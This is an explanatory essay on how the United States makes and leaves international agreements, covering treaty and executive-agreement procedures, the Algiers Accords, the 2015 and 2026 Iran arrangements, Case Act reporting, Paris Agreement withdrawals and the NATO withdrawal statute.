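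Judges have mostly supported the practice or avoided the question. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a tariff law had unlawfully given the president the Senate's treaty power. In 1999 a federal appeals court allowed the United States to send a suspect to the international tribunal for Rwanda under an agreement backed by a statute, rejecting his lawyers' argument that extradition required a treaty. The same year a trial judge upheld NAFTA, finding that, for such an agreement, Congress's power over foreign commerce was at least as broad as the treaty power.

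The appeals court in the NAFTA case, *Made in the USA Foundation v. United States* (2001), dismissed the lawsuit without deciding whether NAFTA should have been a treaty. It held that this was a "political question" for Congress and the president. Courts would probably dismiss a similar lawsuit against a future trade agreement, though a court might be more willing to rule on an agreement that restricted private rights in a new area.

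According to the Congressional Research Service's 2001 study, most legal scholars considered the two methods fully interchangeable, but the American Law Institute's draft for 2026 calls the limits "unclear and contested" (The ALI Adviser). Tribe has the better argument from the text, because the other side cannot easily explain why the framers would have required two-thirds for something a president could do with a majority. But courts give weight to long practice, which makes trade agreements very secure. Practice offers much less support for arms control agreements, for which SALT I is the main precedent.

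### Why arms control still goes to the Senate

The 1961 statute permits both methods, but when the Senate approved the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, it declared that it would approve militarily significant limits only as Article II treaties. It repeated the declaration for START I, START II, the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START. These declarations do not repeal the statute, because one chamber cannot change a law by itself.

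The declarations still carry political weight, because senators can hold up other things a president wants. In 1996 the parties to the conventional forces treaty agreed to change where some of its limits applied. The Clinton administration considered this a technical adjustment and did not plan to seek the Senate's consent. Senate leaders linked the issue to approval of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton submitted the changes in April 1997. The Senate approved them unanimously a month later but attached 14 conditions. One required Clinton to promise to submit a separate agreement on which former Soviet states had inherited the ABM Treaty. Some senators hoped to defeat that agreement.

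Senators have defended their role on other security questions. In 1990 the State Department was inclined to treat the agreement on German reunification as an executive agreement. George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, said this view "hardly merits serious consideration". Bush submitted the agreement as a treaty, and the Senate approved it by 98 votes to 0.

A president who submitted a major arms limitation agreement to both houses would be acting legally but could lose the votes of senators who supported the agreement but objected to the procedure. If 41 senators refused to end debate, the joint resolution would fail. The president would do better to agree on the method of approval with Senate leaders before signing, because some of the same senators would also have to vote for the funding and domestic laws needed to carry out the agreement.

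### Leaving without Congress

Under international law, a president can usually take the United States out of an agreement by following its exit clause. The USMCA, for example, requires six months' written notice. It is less clear whether American law lets a president do this alone when Congress approved the agreement by statute.

In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that Trump could leave NAFTA without Congress's approval. It reasoned that Congress had approved an agreement with an exit clause and had not limited the president's use of that clause. The office also pointed to presidents who had left treaties and other agreements on their own. Trump had threatened to leave NAFTA but replaced it with the USMCA, so no court tested the opinion.

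The main objection is that Congress controls foreign commerce, so the president should need its approval to leave a trade agreement as well as to enter one. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, calls this the "mirror principle". Past practice gives the objection some support. According to the Congressional Research Service, one scholar examined more than 80 terminations of US trade agreements and found that fewer than five lacked some basis in an act of Congress. The Senate Finance Committee also maintained, in its report on the USMCA bill, that the country needed Congress's consent to leave a trade agreement that Congress had approved.

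The Office of Legal Counsel's argument is plausible when Congress has said nothing about withdrawal, but much weaker when Congress has restricted it. Under the statute approving the WTO agreement, Congress's approval ends "if, and only if" Congress enacts a joint resolution to end it. A president therefore probably can't leave lawfully without Congress, although an exit notice might still take effect internationally. Congress could include a clearer rule in any statute approving an agreement, giving other governments more reason to trust the commitment.

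The USMCA, which replaced NAFTA, ends in 2036 unless the leaders of all three countries confirm that they want to extend it, in reviews scheduled to begin in July 2026. The US law implementing the agreement requires the president to consult Congress about the decision but does not expressly require congressional approval. A president can therefore weaken the agreement by refusing to extend it, without giving notice of withdrawal.

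The Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Learning Resources v. Trump* limits what a president can do with tariffs after leaving a trade agreement. On 20 February the Court held, 6–3, that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs. Trump had used that law and others to impose tariffs in 2025 and then offer reductions to the United Kingdom, the European Union and other trading partners. The deals with the United Kingdom and the EU were only political commitments. The ruling reduced his leverage in such deals, but he kept other tariff powers, including one for imports that threaten national security.

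The Court did not decide who may make or end an international agreement. A president who left the USMCA would still need authority from Congress to raise tariffs, and could no longer rely on the emergency powers law for it. The ruling also makes it riskier to claim that a general statute implicitly permits a major agreement, as the Biden administration had claimed of the law that puts the US Trade Representative in charge of trade negotiations. But only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which Congress must speak clearly before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. The other three relied on ordinary statutory interpretation.

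## Three deals with Iran made by presidents alone

The United States made agreements with Iran in 1981, 2015 and 2026 without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or majorities of both houses. Jimmy Carter's was a binding sole executive agreement, Barack Obama's was a political commitment, and Donald Trump's did not specify its legal status.

| | Algiers Accords, 1981 | Nuclear deal, 2015 | Islamabad memorandum, 2026 |
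| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iran's side | Free the hostages, submit to arbitration | Limit its nuclear programme, accept inspections | Reopen the Strait of Hormuz, negotiate on its nuclear programme |
| American side | Return frozen property, end lawsuits | Lift many sanctions | End a blockade, allow oil sales, negotiate on sanctions |
| Outcome | The next president honoured it | The next president left it | Fighting resumed within weeks |

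### The Algiers Accords

Carter froze the Iranian government's property in the United States in November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. He acted under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law that Trump later used for tariffs. American companies with claims against Iran then sued and obtained court orders, called attachments, that set aside some of the frozen property to pay them.

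Iran wanted the property back, so Carter could free the hostages only by taking it from these companies. Iranian officials refused to negotiate with him directly, so Algeria mediated. On 19 January 1981 the Algerian government issued two declarations that both sides accepted. Iran released the 52 hostages the next day, minutes after Ronald Reagan took office.

The United States promised to return the property, lift its trade sanctions, stay out of Iran's internal affairs and end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in U.S. courts. Companies could take their claims to a new tribunal in The Hague instead. Iran left $1 billion of the returned money in an account to pay the winners, and had to add more whenever the balance fell below $500 million. The United States also agreed to bar the hostages' lawsuits, and the hostages could not take their claims to the tribunal.

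### Why the Supreme Court upheld them

Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had studied sites for an Iranian nuclear power plant and was suing for about $3.4 million. It argued that a president could not cancel its attachment or stop its lawsuit. The Supreme Court heard the case on 24 June 1981 and ruled for the government eight days later, in time for a July deadline to transfer the property.

In *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, Justice William Rehnquist found the attachments the easier question because Congress had expressly permitted Carter to nullify them. The 1977 act lets a president nullify rights in foreign property during an emergency.

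No statute let a president suspend lawsuits, however, so Rehnquist had to rely on past practice. Presidents had been settling Americans' claims against foreign governments since 1799, including at least ten times since 1952. Congress had passed a law in 1949 to distribute the proceeds of such settlements. It had also held hearings on the Accords without passing even a resolution against them. Rehnquist concluded that Congress had accepted the practice, and no justice dissented on this point.

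He described the ruling as narrow. It covered a settlement that was "a necessary incident to the resolution of a major foreign policy dispute", and he declined to say that presidents had a general power to settle claims. His reliance on Congress's silence is open to criticism, because Congress may stay silent either because it approves or because a law against the president's action would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

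Two other cases help to show where a president can act alone. In 1933 Franklin Roosevelt recognised the Soviet government and, in the same bargain, took over its claims to property in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld that agreement in *United States v. Belmont* (1937), because the president speaks for the country in recognising foreign governments. But in *United States v. Guy W. Capps* (1953), a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato exports. Congress has the power to regulate foreign commerce and had already set a different procedure for limiting farm imports. (The Supreme Court later upheld the result for another reason.)

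### Why the Accords lasted

Reagan's administration reviewed the Accords for about a month and then decided to honour them. The hostages were already home, so Reagan could have kept the remaining property, but American companies would then have lost the account that secured their claims. The tribunal later awarded American claimants more than $2 billion.

The Accords still blocked a lawsuit more than twenty years later. When former hostages sued Iran, Congress passed legislation to help them, but in *Roeder v. Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) an appeals court held that the legislation was too ambiguous to override the Accords, even though Congress had never approved them.

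### Why Obama chose a political commitment

The 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, also included Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on enriching uranium, many of them for 10 or 15 years, and closer inspection by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. The State Department told Congress that the plan was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, and that no one had signed it.

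The Obama administration probably chose this form mainly because of the Senate, where Republicans held 54 seats and almost all of them opposed the deal. In July 2015, a congressman asked Secretary of State John Kerry why the deal was not a treaty. Kerry, who as a senator in 2012 had been unable to bring the Law of the Sea Convention to the Senate floor, answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore".

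A political commitment was also more flexible, because the United States could reimpose sanctions without breaking a treaty if Iran cheated. Obama could carry out the American side without a new law by using waivers that Congress had written into its sanctions statutes. Without those waivers, he would have lacked the legal authority to keep his promises.

The United Nations Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231, which ended earlier UN sanctions and set out how they could return. But the resolution mostly just called on countries to support the deal, and Obama's administration did not treat it as making the whole deal legally binding.

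### The letter from 47 senators

On 9 March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators led by Tom Cotton of Arkansas published an open letter to Iran's leaders. They wrote that if Congress did not approve a deal, the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen" and later Congresses could change its terms.

Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter a propaganda ploy and said that revoking the agreement would be a blatant violation of international law. He would have been right about a binding executive agreement that did not allow withdrawal. But the administration confirmed two days later that it was negotiating a political commitment, for which his argument was much less convincing.

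The letter may have been bad diplomacy, but its prediction was accurate. It also weakened any later complaint that the United States had hidden the risk, because nearly half the Senate had warned Iran before Iran agreed to the deal.

### How the review law reversed the burden

Bob Corker, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had not signed the letter. He negotiated a bill with Democrats to give Congress time to examine any deal before sanctions relief began. Obama had threatened to veto an earlier version but accepted the compromise. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act passed the Senate by 98 votes to 1, with only Cotton against, and the House by 400 to 25. Obama signed it on 22 May 2015.

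The act covers any agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, whether or not it is legally binding. It works as follows:

1. The president must send Congress the full text and related documents within five days of reaching an agreement.
2. Congress normally has 30 days to review it. For a deal submitted in the summer of 2015, it had 60.
3. During the review, the president may not relieve Iran of sanctions that Congress has imposed by statute.
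4. If Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval, the president may not use the waivers. If it does nothing, relief can begin.

The president can veto a resolution of disapproval, and Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each house. So the deal's opponents, rather than its supporters, needed a two-thirds majority.

| Procedure | What supporters of the deal would need, if every member voted |
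| --- | --- |
| Article II treaty | 67 senators |
| Congressional-executive agreement | 60 senators to end debate, then a majority in each house |
| Review under the 2015 act | 41 senators to block a vote on disapproval, or 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain a veto |

Obama had the support of 34 senators by 2 September. Eight days later the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution disapproving the deal, two votes short of the 60 needed, although four Democrats had joined all 54 Republicans. Two more attempts to end debate failed. In the House, a bill to approve the deal lost by 162 votes to 269, but that vote had no legal effect. The deal went ahead with the support of 42 senators and 162 representatives, too few for a treaty or an ordinary statute.

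Critics said the act had turned the Treaty Clause upside down. Ron Johnson, a Republican from Wisconsin, had proposed an amendment requiring Senate consent to the deal as a treaty, but the Senate rejected it by 57 votes to 39. The criticism is fair if the alternative was a treaty. But without the act, Obama could have used his waivers as soon as he reached a deal, and Congress would have had no right to a pause or to the documents. The act gave Congress more control over a political commitment than it would otherwise have had, though not enough to stop one that a third of either house supported.

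### The exit in 2018

The act also required the president to certify every 90 days that Iran was complying and that continued sanctions relief was in American interests. In October 2017, Trump refused to certify this. For the next 60 days, Congress could reimpose sanctions under special rules that prevented a filibuster, but it did not.

On 8 May 2018 Trump left the deal anyway, which he could do without anyone's approval. He ended the waivers, and American sanctions returned over the next six months. The negotiations had taken 20 months, and the deal had lasted about two and a half years, according to *The Iran Deal*, an Executive Functions essay on presidential power. Few American businesses had much to lose when the deal ended, unlike the companies that had relied on the Algiers account.

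Because the deal created no legal obligations, Iran could not sue for breach of it and instead sued at the International Court of Justice under a 1955 treaty of friendship. In October 2018 the court ordered the United States to exempt humanitarian goods and aircraft safety parts from the renewed sanctions. The Trump administration announced the same day that it was ending that treaty too.

### The guarantee Biden could not give

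Iran kept to the nuclear limits for about a year after Trump withdrew from the deal, then began to exceed them. Joe Biden opened indirect talks in 2021 on reviving the deal. Iran's negotiators wanted a guarantee that no later president would withdraw, and American officials answered that Biden could not bind his successors to a political commitment.

Biden could not have given the deal a stronger legal form. In a Senate split 50–50, he would have needed at least 17 Republicans to approve a treaty, or ten to end debate on a statute restricting withdrawal. In March 2022, 49 of the 50 Republican senators said they would do everything in their power to reverse a deal they considered too weak. Biden could commit himself only for his own time in office, and foreign companies would have hesitated to invest in Iran on that basis.

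The talks stalled later that year, partly over Iran's demand for a guarantee, which Obama's choice of form for the deal had made very hard to meet. The two sides also disagreed about an IAEA investigation and about American measures against Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

### The memorandum of June 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Trump did not ask Congress first. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil exports, by targeting ships. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April and then mediated talks on a longer agreement. On 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding separately, in Versailles and Tehran (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

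An official first gave reporters the text by reading it aloud, according to Axios' *Full text of U.S.-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026). The written version, in NPR's *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement* (2026), has 14 paragraphs. It declares the "immediate and permanent termination" of military operations and gives negotiators 60 days to reach a final deal, though they could extend that deadline. Iran would let commercial ships through the strait without charge for those 60 days. The United States would end its naval blockade within 30 days and immediately allow Iranian oil sales.

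Iran repeated that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and promised not to change its nuclear programme during the talks. It also agreed that its enriched uranium would at least be diluted under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be negotiated. The 2015 deal set many technical limits, while the memo was "more of a framework", according to CBS News' *Here's how Trump's memo of understanding with Iran compares* (2026).

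Trump could not have delivered everything in the memorandum alone. It committed the United States to end "all types of sanctions" on a schedule in the final deal. A president can waive many sanctions, but only Congress can repeal the statutes behind them. The United States also agreed to develop a plan with regional partners for at least $300 billion of reconstruction in Iran, and Congress would have to appropriate any public money the United States contributed.

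### Whether it was binding

A document called a "memorandum of understanding" can be binding if the parties intend it to be. American officials drafting a political commitment usually avoid words like "agree" and "undertake", but this memorandum uses both repeatedly. That wording and the two presidents' signatures suggest that it is a binding sole executive agreement.

Other features suggest a political commitment. Much of the text only promises further negotiation, and the Security Council was to make the final deal binding, not the memorandum. The text has no clause on its legal status, withdrawal or Congress. According to Alhurra's *Declared Dead, Never Buried* (2026), a senior American official later called the memorandum "performance-based", which suggests that the administration felt free to stop complying if Iran stopped. The text can be read either way. For the ceasefire, the difference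 matters little in American law, because the commander-in-chief power probably allows a president to agree to stop fighting.

### Whether Congress reviewed it

The 2015 act was still in force, and the memorandum seems to meet its broad definition of an agreement because one paragraph deals with enriched uranium. The administration could argue that the real nuclear agreement was still to come, but the act covers agreements of any form. Senators from both parties demanded a review (Roll Call's *Congress must review Iran agreement, senators say* (2026)). On 16 June Trump said he was willing to send the deal to Congress, where many Republicans said they knew little about it (The Straits Times' *US lawmakers in the dark on Iran deal* (2026)).

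It is unclear whether Trump formally submitted the text to Congress, but the Treasury eased sanctions without waiting for a review. Davenport reports that it quickly issued a licence for Iranian oil sales until 21 August. The administration revoked the licence in early July after attacks on shipping (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026)). Even if Trump had sent Congress the text on the day he signed it, the 30-day review would have lasted until 17 July, so the administration issued and revoked the licence while the act, if it applied, barred relief from statutory sanctions.

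A full review would probably not have stopped the memorandum either. Executive Functions expected a review to delay sanctions relief at most, because opponents had no prospect of winning two-thirds of both houses.

### A deal that neither side formally ended

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks, when the United States accused Iran of drone attacks on two ships and retaliated. Negotiators still met in Doha. On 7 July three more ships were attacked in the strait. The next day Trump said of the memorandum, "To me, I think it's over", but added that his negotiators could keep talking. American forces launched new strikes within hours, according to Pamuk, Slattery and Ramadan (2026).

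On 10 July Trump notified Congress of renewed hostilities, which started a new 60-day period for using force without congressional approval. Three days later he announced that the blockade was back. In mid-July neither government had formally withdrawn from the memorandum, Alhurra reports, and Iran's foreign minister was still citing it in talks with Oman. The memorandum had no exit clause, so it was unclear when it stopped applying.

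The 60 days ended in August without a final deal, as even Iran's state broadcaster acknowledged (PressTV, *Islamabad MoU*, 2026). In early November the two governments were negotiating indirectly through Qatar and Pakistan, according to AFP's *US signals 'progress' in talks with Iran to avert renewed war* (2026). On 19 November the Senate voted 51 to 48 against a resolution to limit Trump's war powers (The Delaware Dispatch, *270 days, 23 U.S. dead, 2 carriers*, 2026).

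Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, has since said that the memorandum is no longer on the agenda, according to Dunya News' *Islamabad memorandum no longer on agenda, send new proposal* (8 December 2026). Iran had sent a new proposal based largely on the same framework. Its main condition was a credible guarantee that the war would not resume, which is a harder promise to make than the one Biden had been unable to give.

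### What presidents must report to Congress

The review act covers only Iran. For other countries, Congress depends mainly on the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 (the Case Act). It requires the executive branch to report agreements but does not let Congress block them. Congress passed it after a Senate subcommittee discovered undisclosed agreements on military aid and bases. The act originally gave the State Department 60 days after an agreement took effect to send Congress the text.

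Since the 2022 amendment took effect in September 2023, the department has had to report binding agreements and significant non-binding instruments after officials conclude them and again after they take effect. It must identify the legal authority for each and publish most of them within 120 days of their taking effect.

Agencies must consult the State Department before concluding a binding agreement. They need no such clearance for a political commitment, and they initially decide whether it is significant enough to report. The department asks every agency for these instruments each month.

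The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the new system in *International Commitments* (2026). The State Department reported 311 agreements and non-binding instruments between October 2023 and March 2025, and 90 of them (29 percent) were late at least once. The rate was slightly higher for binding agreements (30 percent) than for non-binding instruments (25 percent). The late ones missed an average of 2.3 monthly reports, and Congress learned of one agreement about five months after officials had concluded it.

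GAO also found that the department did not collect the legal authorities for non-binding instruments, which it must report. The department missed the publication deadline about half the time and spread the material over four web pages that could not be searched together. It accepted five of GAO's seven recommendations. The audit measured delays in what the department reported, so its figures do not measure how many significant commitments agencies left out.

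Trump signed the Islamabad memorandum on 17 June, and the department had until the end of July to report it. By then the United States was bombing Iran again, so even a report made on time could have come too late to matter.

The Case Act exempts non-binding instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, regardless of how sensitive or important the subject is. Secrecy alone does not justify the exemption, because the State Department can already send Congress classified texts and keep them off its website. A promise between two defence ministries could affect foreign policy as much as one between diplomats, yet Congress's foreign affairs committees would have no right under the act to see it.

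## The Paris Agreement and the power to leave and rejoin

Barack Obama brought the United States into the Paris Agreement on climate change in 2016 without a vote in Congress. The country has since left, rejoined and left again, each time by decision of a new president. In 2026 Donald Trump also gave notice that the United States would leave the 1992 United Nations climate convention, on which the Paris Agreement depends. The Senate had approved that convention without opposition, but Trump did not ask the Senate before giving notice.

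### The Senate's warning in 1997

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change set up yearly conferences and required countries to report their emissions. It also called on industrialised countries to bring emissions back to their 1990 level by 2000, but at American insistence this aim was not legally binding. The Senate approved the convention by voice vote in 1992, according to *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*, a Just Security article by the former climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith. The Foreign Relations Committee noted at the time that adopting binding targets and timetables later would need the Senate's consent.

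Five years later, governments were negotiating such targets. On 25 July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It urged Bill Clinton not to sign an agreement that required industrialised countries to limit their emissions without requiring developing countries to accept specific limits over the same period. It also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but it received nearly three times the votes needed to block a treaty.

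The Kyoto Protocol, completed that December, set binding targets only for industrialised countries. The Clinton administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

### How Obama avoided a vote

When governments met in Paris in December 2015, Obama would have needed the votes of at least 21 Republican senators to win Senate consent to a treaty. His negotiators had been planning for this since at least 2014. A press report from that year, quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Obama's Plan to Avoid Senate Review of the Paris Protocol*, described a "hybrid" agreement that would combine the convention's binding rules with voluntary emissions pledges. The negotiators argued that the agreement would need no new vote because it would update a treaty the Senate had already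 approved.

The Paris Agreement largely follows that plan. Each country must submit an emissions target, renew it every five years and report on its progress, but has no legal duty to meet it. Developing countries submit targets too, which dealt with the main complaint in the 1997 resolution.

A single word in the final draft, which the French hosts circulated on 12 December, nearly upset the plan. One article said that developed countries "shall" continue taking the lead by undertaking economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, but that developing countries "should" keep improving their efforts. In treaty language "shall" normally creates a legal duty, so the draft could have bound the United States to an emissions target while leaving China and India free, much as Kyoto had. Secretary of State John Kerry told the hosts that the United States could not accept it. Officials changed "shall"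 to "should" and read out the change among a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement that evening.

*Legal Options for U.S. Acceptance of a New Climate Change Agreement*, written before the Paris conference, concluded that the need for congressional approval would depend on the agreement's contents. If Obama accepted binding targets without that approval, he would be ignoring the Senate's 1992 position and taking on a duty that he might need new laws to meet. If the targets were not binding, he could carry out the US part of the agreement under the convention and existing statutes. His administration treated Paris as an executive agreement.

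Opponents thought that calling Paris an executive agreement was a way around the Constitution. They could point out that the United States had traditionally handled major environmental issues as treaties, as the Congressional Research Service (2010) had observed. But the binding parts of Paris mostly require planning and reporting, and the Senate had already accepted similar duties in 1992. Obama's legal position was therefore reasonable, but no one in Congress had voted for the agreement, and the next president had no political reason to keep it.

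### Out, in and out again

| President | Decision | Took effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obama joins | Signed April 2016, accepted September 2016 | 4 November 2016 |
| Trump leaves | Announced June 2017, formal notice November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Biden rejoins | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Trump leaves again | Ordered 20 January 2025, formal notice 27 January | 27 January 2026 |

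The first exit took more than three years because the agreement bars a country from giving notice in its first three years as a party. Withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. Trump waited out both periods, so the exit took effect the day after the 2020 election, which he lost. Joe Biden rejoined with only a signature and a 30-day wait.

By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, and the second exit took effect one year after notice (United Nations depositary notification, 2025). The United States also dropped Biden's target of cutting emissions by 50 to 52 percent (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program). The Executive Functions essay on the Iran deal cites Paris as an example of policy that "seesaws" when it rests on one president's decision, and predicts that the pattern will continue if a Democrat wins in 2028.

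The Paris Agreement's waiting periods slowed Trump's withdrawal more than anything in American law did. They could keep the United States formally in the agreement, but they could not make his administration pursue a voluntary target.

### Leaving a treaty the Senate had approved

During his first term, Trump withdrew from the Paris Agreement but stayed in the 1992 convention. On 7 January 2026 he ordered the United States out of more than 60 international agreements and organisations, including the convention. His memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding, so it was at first unclear whether he would formally leave. The United States gave notice on 27 February, according to the United Nations' depositary notification (2026), and will cease to be a party on 27 February 2027. No other country has ever left the convention, according to *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and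 Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026).

The practical change may be small. The administration had already stopped attending important meetings, and in 2025 it failed to submit an emissions report that the convention required. Nevitt (2026), in *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, expected people to judge the UN climate conference that November mainly by which countries filled the gap left by the United States.

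The legal change is larger, because only parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement. Biden rejoined the agreement in 2021, but a future president will have to rejoin the convention first.

Senate consent made the convention harder to join than the Paris Agreement but no harder to leave. In both cases Trump sent a notice and had to wait a year for the withdrawal to take effect. (The 2015 Iran deal, which he left in 2018, was only a political commitment and had no such waiting period.) A two-thirds vote shows that an agreement had broad support when the Senate approved it, but does not by itself keep a president from withdrawing decades later.

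### Who may end a treaty

The Constitution sets out how the United States makes treaties but has no clause on ending them, so it is unclear who may decide to withdraw from one.

The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) shows that the decision to end a treaty has largely passed from Congress to the president. In 1798 Congress ended four treaties with France by statute. For most of the 19th century Congress, or occasionally the Senate alone, authorised or instructed presidents to give notice of termination, and presidents generally complied. William McKinley was the first president to act alone, when he ended parts of a trade treaty with Switzerland in 1899. Presidents acted alone more often from Franklin Roosevelt's time, and this is now the usual method. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty this way in 2002, thirty years after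 the Senate had approved it almost unanimously.

Supporters of presidential power compare treaties to appointments, because the Senate must confirm a cabinet secretary but the president can dismiss one alone. Opponents compare treaties to statutes, because the Constitution makes both the "supreme Law of the Land" and a president cannot repeal a statute alone. Harold Koh applies his "mirror principle" to treaties as well as to trade agreements. The comparison with statutes is imperfect, because Congress can pass a statute over a president's veto, but no treaty can take effect unless the president ratifies it. Neither comparison settles the question, so lawyers give much weight to what presidents have done and Congress has accepted.

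The Supreme Court had a chance to decide whether a president can end a treaty alone in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Jimmy Carter had ended a 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan to establish relations with China, and Senator Barry Goldwater of Arizona sued with other members of Congress. A trial judge ruled that Carter could not act alone, and an appeals court ruled that he could. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without answering the question. Four justices thought it was a political question. Justice Lewis Powell thought it was too early for the courts to intervene, because Congress had taken no formal action against Carter. If Congress had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

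Most scholars now think a president, acting alone, may withdraw from a treaty if the treaty permits it and neither the Senate's resolution of ratification nor a statute forbids it. Trump's withdrawal from the climate convention meets that test. Koh also says in Schonhardt (2026), *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that the withdrawal would be hard to challenge in court. A plaintiff needs "standing", meaning a concrete personal injury that a court could remedy. Climate change harms almost everyone, and the convention does not oblige the United States to make specific cuts, so even a state with flood damage would struggle to trace its losses to the withdrawal.

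### The NATO statute

Congress has restricted withdrawal from one treaty. The annual defence law passed in December 2023 includes a provision, sponsored by Senators Tim Kaine and Marco Rubio, that forbids a president to suspend or leave the North Atlantic Treaty without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress. The provision also bars spending on an unapproved withdrawal and requires that the foreign affairs committees be notified 180 days in advance. It was apparently the first law of its kind.

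The statute may soon matter. In April 2026, Trump was angry that allies had not helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz and said he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). By October his officials were saying they had no plans to leave.

If Trump tried to leave, his lawyers would probably rely on a 2020 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Congress had required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Trump notified the other parties without giving Congress that warning. The office concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional because the power to leave treaties belongs exclusively to the president. The executive branch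 seems never to have publicly claimed that exclusive power before.

Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Goldsmith in *Can Trump Pull Out of NATO?* that he did not think the claim would justify ignoring the NATO statute. He pointed out that the same office had relied on Congress's silence two years earlier, when it said Trump could leave NAFTA. If Congress could not restrict withdrawal, its silence would have been irrelevant. Presidents also worked with Congress to end treaties for most of the country's first century, which is hard to reconcile with an exclusive power.

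Each side can cite one of the Supreme Court's two rulings in a dispute over passports. Congress had passed a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace, and the State Department refused to apply it. In 2012 the Court held that judges could decide whether the law was constitutional, which makes them less likely to dismiss a NATO case as a political question. But in 2015 it struck the law down, because only the president can recognise foreign governments. Bradley replies that presidents had always claimed recognition as theirs alone, and his argument is stronger. No president can make a treaty without the Senate, so it would be odd if Congress could have no say in ending one.

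Finding someone who could sue would be harder. Courts rarely let individual members of Congress do so, because the injury is to Congress as a whole. An early version of the provision included a mechanism for authorising a lawsuit on behalf of the Senate or House, but negotiators removed that mechanism. Bradley suggests that American contractors or employees of NATO who stood to lose money might qualify. They would have some time to sue, because withdrawal takes a year.

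In September 2026, Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act to strengthen the restriction. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that the bill would end any withdrawal action after 30 days unless Congress approved it, and that courts would hear challenges on an expedited schedule. Faster procedures would help a plaintiff with standing, but Congress cannot remove the constitutional requirement that a plaintiff show an injury.

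Even an enforceable statute would protect only formal membership. A president could still bring troops home or cast doubt on whether the United States would defend an ally. The Senate could also make limits on withdrawal a condition of its consent to a new treaty. Bradley thinks it could have done so for NATO in 1949. The executive branch might challenge such a condition too, but the president would have accepted it by ratifying the treaty.

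### Rejoining on the consent of 1992

Biniaz and Galbraith argue in Just Security that a later president can rejoin the climate convention without another Senate vote. They say the 1992 resolution remains in effect unless the Senate repeals it. The resolution has no expiry date and does not limit the president to a single ratification. Nevitt and Patel agree, and calculate that a president who took office in 2029 could return the United States to both the convention and the Paris Agreement within 120 days.

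This view has some partial precedents. Richard Nixon ratified a convention on diplomatic relations in 1972, seven years after the Senate consented to it. In 2003 George W. Bush brought the United States back into UNESCO, the UN's cultural organisation, under the 1946 statute that first authorised membership. Supporters also argue that their reading respects the Senate, because otherwise one president could permanently cancel the effect of its vote.

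The former official Stephen Rademaker argued against this in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (2021). He thinks Senate consent authorises the president to ratify a treaty only once. If it could be used repeatedly, a president might revive the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan and commit the United States to a possible war with China based on a 1955 vote. Supporters reply that Congress implicitly cancelled that consent by passing a 1979 law on unofficial relations with Taiwan. Rademaker answers that the president would in practice decide which old votes were still valid, because courts would probably refuse to hear a challenge.

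He also compares treaties to appointments. The Senate's resolutions confirming officials have no expiry date either, but no one thinks a president could reappoint a former defence secretary without a new vote. This is a serious problem for the other side, because both kinds of resolution rest on the same clause of the Constitution and use similar words. The precedents do not fully answer it, because Nixon was ratifying for the first time and the authority for UNESCO came from an act of Congress.

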